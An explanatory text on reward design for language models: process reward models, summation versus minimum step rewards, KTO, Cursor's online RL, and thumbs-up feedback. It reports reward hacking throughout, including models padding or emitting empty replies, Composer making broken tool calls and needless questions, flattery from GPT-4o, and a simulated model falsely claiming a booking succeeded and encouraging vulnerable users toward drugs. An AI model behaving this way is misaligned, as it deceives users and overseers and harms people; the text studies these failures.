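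*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes TIPS, a way to train a step checker without any step labels. The model reads a solution, reasons in writing, labels each step good or bad, and then decides whether the whole solution is right. It gets a reward of 1 if that verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend directly on the step labels, but a model that finds the faulty step is more likely to reach the right verdict.

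The table gives results on ProcessBench, a test in which the checker must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and solutions without them.

| Source of the training labels | Checker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo estimation | SCAN, built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.7 |
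| A stronger model | UniversalPRM-7B | 74.3 |
| Whole solutions only | TIPS, built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 77.7 |
| Whole solutions only | TIPS, built on Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.2 |
| None | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 |
| None | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 |

The checker trained on human labels started from an older model, so its low score doesn't show that people label badly. SCAN and TIPS are fairer to compare because they started from the same model, and TIPS scores 16 points higher with only 3,200 labelled solutions.

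Fan and colleagues also prove when this should work. Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the model can't tell which without thinking. If its verdicts after thinking are wrong 10% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. If the step labels fully determine whether the solution is right, the model's thoughts must then contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. The guarantee weakens when the steps only loosely determine the result. On tasks where an agent uses tools and talks to users, TIPS raised the share of first errors found from 43.7% to only 49.1%.

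*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that checkers that reason in writing give scores bunched close to 0 or 1, and that after marking one step as wrong they are more likely to mark later steps as wrong too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that automatic labels can still be worse than those from people or from language models acting as judges, though it helps to keep only the labels that several methods agree on. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some newer checkers learn from formal verification tools instead of people.

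### Why adding up step scores fails

A process reward model that picks well among finished solutions can still be a poor source of reward. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues trained one on the 2023 labels and used its scores to train language models on mathematics problems. When they added up the scores in the usual way, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, one model's average on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

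Suppose a solution starts with two planning remarks, then makes a calculation error, then states a conclusion. With no discounting, the returns are:

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Minimum method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning remark | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2. Planning remark | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3. Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4. Conclusion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

When the scores are summed, the model learns to make more planning remarks even though the solution is wrong. Three more remarks at 0.5 each would raise the total from 0.6 to 2.1, and leaving out the risky calculation as well would raise it to 2.7. The models in the experiment similarly learned to think without solving the problem. This is a version of the positive circuits problem.

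Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. To do this without rewriting the training program, they multiply each score *r*ᵢ by a weight,

e^(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ e^(−*r*ⱼ/*T*),

and then add up the results as before. With their setting of *T* = 0.1, the wrong calculation gets more than 99.9% of the weight. Planning remarks no longer help, because the minimum stays at −0.6 however many the model adds.

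But leaving out the calculation would still help, since the minimum would then be 0.3. A model can avoid every bad step by writing almost nothing. Models trained only on step scores did this around update 270, producing replies such as "Thank you." or no text at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which scores each step without accounting for the fact that nothing comes after it.

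Taking logarithms has a similar weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives each step a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. The rewards then add up to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, which is −0.35 for the four-step solution scored earlier with neutral counted as good. Each step's reward is negative, so padding lowers the total, but an empty solution would total 0, higher than any other solution.

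Adding correct final answers for a tenth of the training problems kept the minimum method stable. The model that Cheng and colleagues studied most averaged 53.3% on the five tests when trained with this mixture, compared with 48.3% when trained only on checked final answers. Almost all of the gain came from one test, where the scores were 82.5% and 60%. The averages on the other four differed by less than a point. Two other models gained 2.7 and 3.8 points from the mixture. The evidence that step scores speed up learning is more convincing, because models trained with them needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one test.

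*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that models "farm" reward by repeating early steps that earn partial credit, and applies a penalty of 0.3 if a solution loops without reaching the right answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates step rewards as easier to exploit through length than rewards for the final result.

### Step rewards in large-scale training

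The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models but decided not to use them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since machine labels may be unsatisfactory and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned step reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the training process.

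For mathematics and code, DeepSeek rewarded correct final results and the required format instead of individual reasoning steps. Like Lightman and colleagues, the company found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, but it judged that their benefit during training didn't justify the extra computation. It added that its failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

Results from 2026 suggest that step rewards can help on long tasks if their influence ends early. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to edit film trailers with software tools. One language model judged the finished work and another scored every turn, where a turn is one action such as inspecting a clip. The program calculated

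advantage of a turn = advantage of the result + λ × advantage of the turn's own score.

It compared each turn's score with those of other attempts at the same point in the task. In one version, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates, while in another it fell to 0 between updates 20 and 30.

With a fixed λ, the step rewards at first encouraged useful habits such as looking at the footage. Later the model reasoned for too long and made redundant tool calls. Its step rewards kept rising while it finished fewer tasks, and in three of the four types of task it ended up worse than a model trained only on results. With the fading λ, the overall score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 with training on results alone and 0.284 before training. Most of the improvement came from Fine Cut, a task that took more than 60 turns, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293.

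Not summing scores across turns is therefore not enough to prevent padding. The formula gives each turn only its own score, so no turn was rewarded for later ones, yet the model still learned to make calls that looked good to the judge. The film experiment is small, though. Zhao and colleagues tested each trained model four times on 81 tasks, which reduces noise in the test but doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

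### Learning from single labels on whole answers

Companies often train chat models on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. Users usually see only one answer and give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A designer can train a separate reward model on labels for single answers, as DeepSeek-AI did for safety with 106,000 questions and answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It used pairs of answers to judge helpfulness.

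*KTO* (2024) introduced a way to train on single labels without a separate reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses. It uses the language model's own probabilities as a reward. For a question *x* and an answer *y*,

*r* = ln(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)),

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy from before training. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, its reward is ln 2 = 0.69. The loss for one label is

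good: λ₊ × (1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*)))

bad: λ₋ × (1 − σ(β(*z* − *r*))),

where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The baseline *z* estimates how far the model has moved from its starting point on answers in general, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in *r*. The designer can use the weights λ₊ and λ₋ to make bad labels count for more than good ones, or to compensate when one kind is rare.

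Let β and both weights be 1 and *z* be 0. Before training, *r* is 0 and either label has a loss of 0.5. If the model doubles the probability of the answer, *r* rises to 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.33 for a "good" label and rises to 0.67 for a "bad" one. If *z* has also risen to 0.69, the loss returns to 0.5, because a good answer's loss falls below 0.5 only when *r* exceeds *z*, which measures how far the model has moved in general. This baseline comes from the model, so the formula doesn't require a record of what the user was comparing the answer with, but it can't recover that information.

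In the experiments in *KTO*, this did as well as or better than methods that learn from pairs, though the paper concludes that no single loss is best for every task. A simpler method treats *r* as the log-odds of a "good" label and fits it by cross-entropy, with a loss of −ln σ(*r*) for a good answer and −ln σ(−*r*) for a bad one. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, showed why this works. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for pairs, has the loss

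−ln σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)).

For the same two answers, the two classifier losses always add up to more than the DPO loss. If the model has doubled the probability of the good answer and halved that of the bad one, the classifier losses total 0.81 and the DPO loss is 0.22. Pushing the classifier total towards zero therefore pushes the DPO loss towards zero too, even though the classifier never compares the answers.

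KTO is less sensitive than the classifier to a label that strongly contradicts the model, which helps if the label is a mistake but slows learning if it is correct. Suppose a user approves of an answer that the model has made nine times less likely. With β and the weights at 1 and *z* at 0, the classifier's cross-entropy loss pushes the answer's reward up with a strength of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for an answer whose probability hasn't changed. For KTO, the strengths are 0.09 and 0.25.

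Jung and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that people give thumbs-up and thumbs-down to different kinds of questions. If hard questions attract most of the thumbs-down, a method that doesn't adjust for this may treat an answer as bad because its question was hard. Their method matched DPO and KTO on paired data, and worked on three sets of single labels with two starting models. *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to factual accuracy and notes that it works well when one label is much more common than the other. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to models that refine a whole passage instead of writing from left to right.

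### Accepted and rejected suggestions

A user's ordinary behaviour can also supply labels. Cursor, a code editor, includes a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Nobody presses the key in order to teach the model, so an acceptance is not strictly a critique, but the company treats it like one. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they chose the rewards. Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

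0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is above 0 only when *p* is above 25%.

Other numbers would set a different threshold. With 1 for accepted and −1 for rejected, a suggestion would need a 50% chance of being accepted. With 1 and 0, the model would gain by showing every suggestion that had any chance. Unlike in the corridor, the designer can choose the number for "bad" by deciding how many unwanted suggestions a useful one makes up for, which people can judge. A threshold of 25% means that one useful suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones.

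The real reward also accounts for the size of the edit and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Like COACH, the model learns by a policy-gradient method, which needs labels on the current model's own suggestions. The company therefore has to give users each new version before it can collect the next batch of labels, and a round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28% in relative terms. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work and had fewer to ignore. These figures don't show whether the accepted code was correct.

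Someone also has to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reconstruction of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore labels a suggestion bad even if the programmer is still reading it after 10 seconds.

Cursor later used live feedback to train Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks. According to a summary by daily.dev, users' dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code. But the agent learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A reward of 0 for showing nothing is appropriate for Tab, because showing nothing is sensible when a suggestion is unlikely to succeed. An agent that has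 been asked to do a task can misuse this option, because doing nothing useful may be safer than making an edit the user could reject.

### Thumbs-up data and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

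Suppose an honest answer gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.6 from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, while a flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.9. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the answers tie at 1.6. If other changes halve the weight of the main reward, the honest answer gets 1.1 and the flattering one 1.25, so the model learns to flatter even though the labels haven't changed.

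Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs data, so it was likely to miss any fault that users rewarded. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

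This is good evidence that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to flattery, but not that it was the main cause. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI has not published separate results for each change.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of user labels in simulation. They repeatedly had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, and trained the model on them with KTO. The model had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to get approval. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence. In political conversations, it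 agreed with extreme opinions.

In another test, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. These labels were systematically wrong, because none of the users could see the tool. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. It can do this because the state includes what the user has revealed about themselves. If the model couldn't tell the users apart, harmful advice would displease 98% of them, so it would disappear. The users' descriptions hinted at gullibility, but the effect persisted when Williams and colleagues removed those hints and left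 other differences.

Neither remedy they tried was reliable. Mixing in standard safety data made the model look better on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about success and discourage users from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models, and they showed none in the model that targeted 2% of users.

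The study's main weakness is that language models played the users. Williams and colleagues accept that one setting, in which users took harmful advice and then enjoyed the result, was unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, because only a few real users would have to reward harmful answers. The experiment doesn't show how many real users reward such answers. Paid labellers can also have blind spots, but a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on labellers in general.
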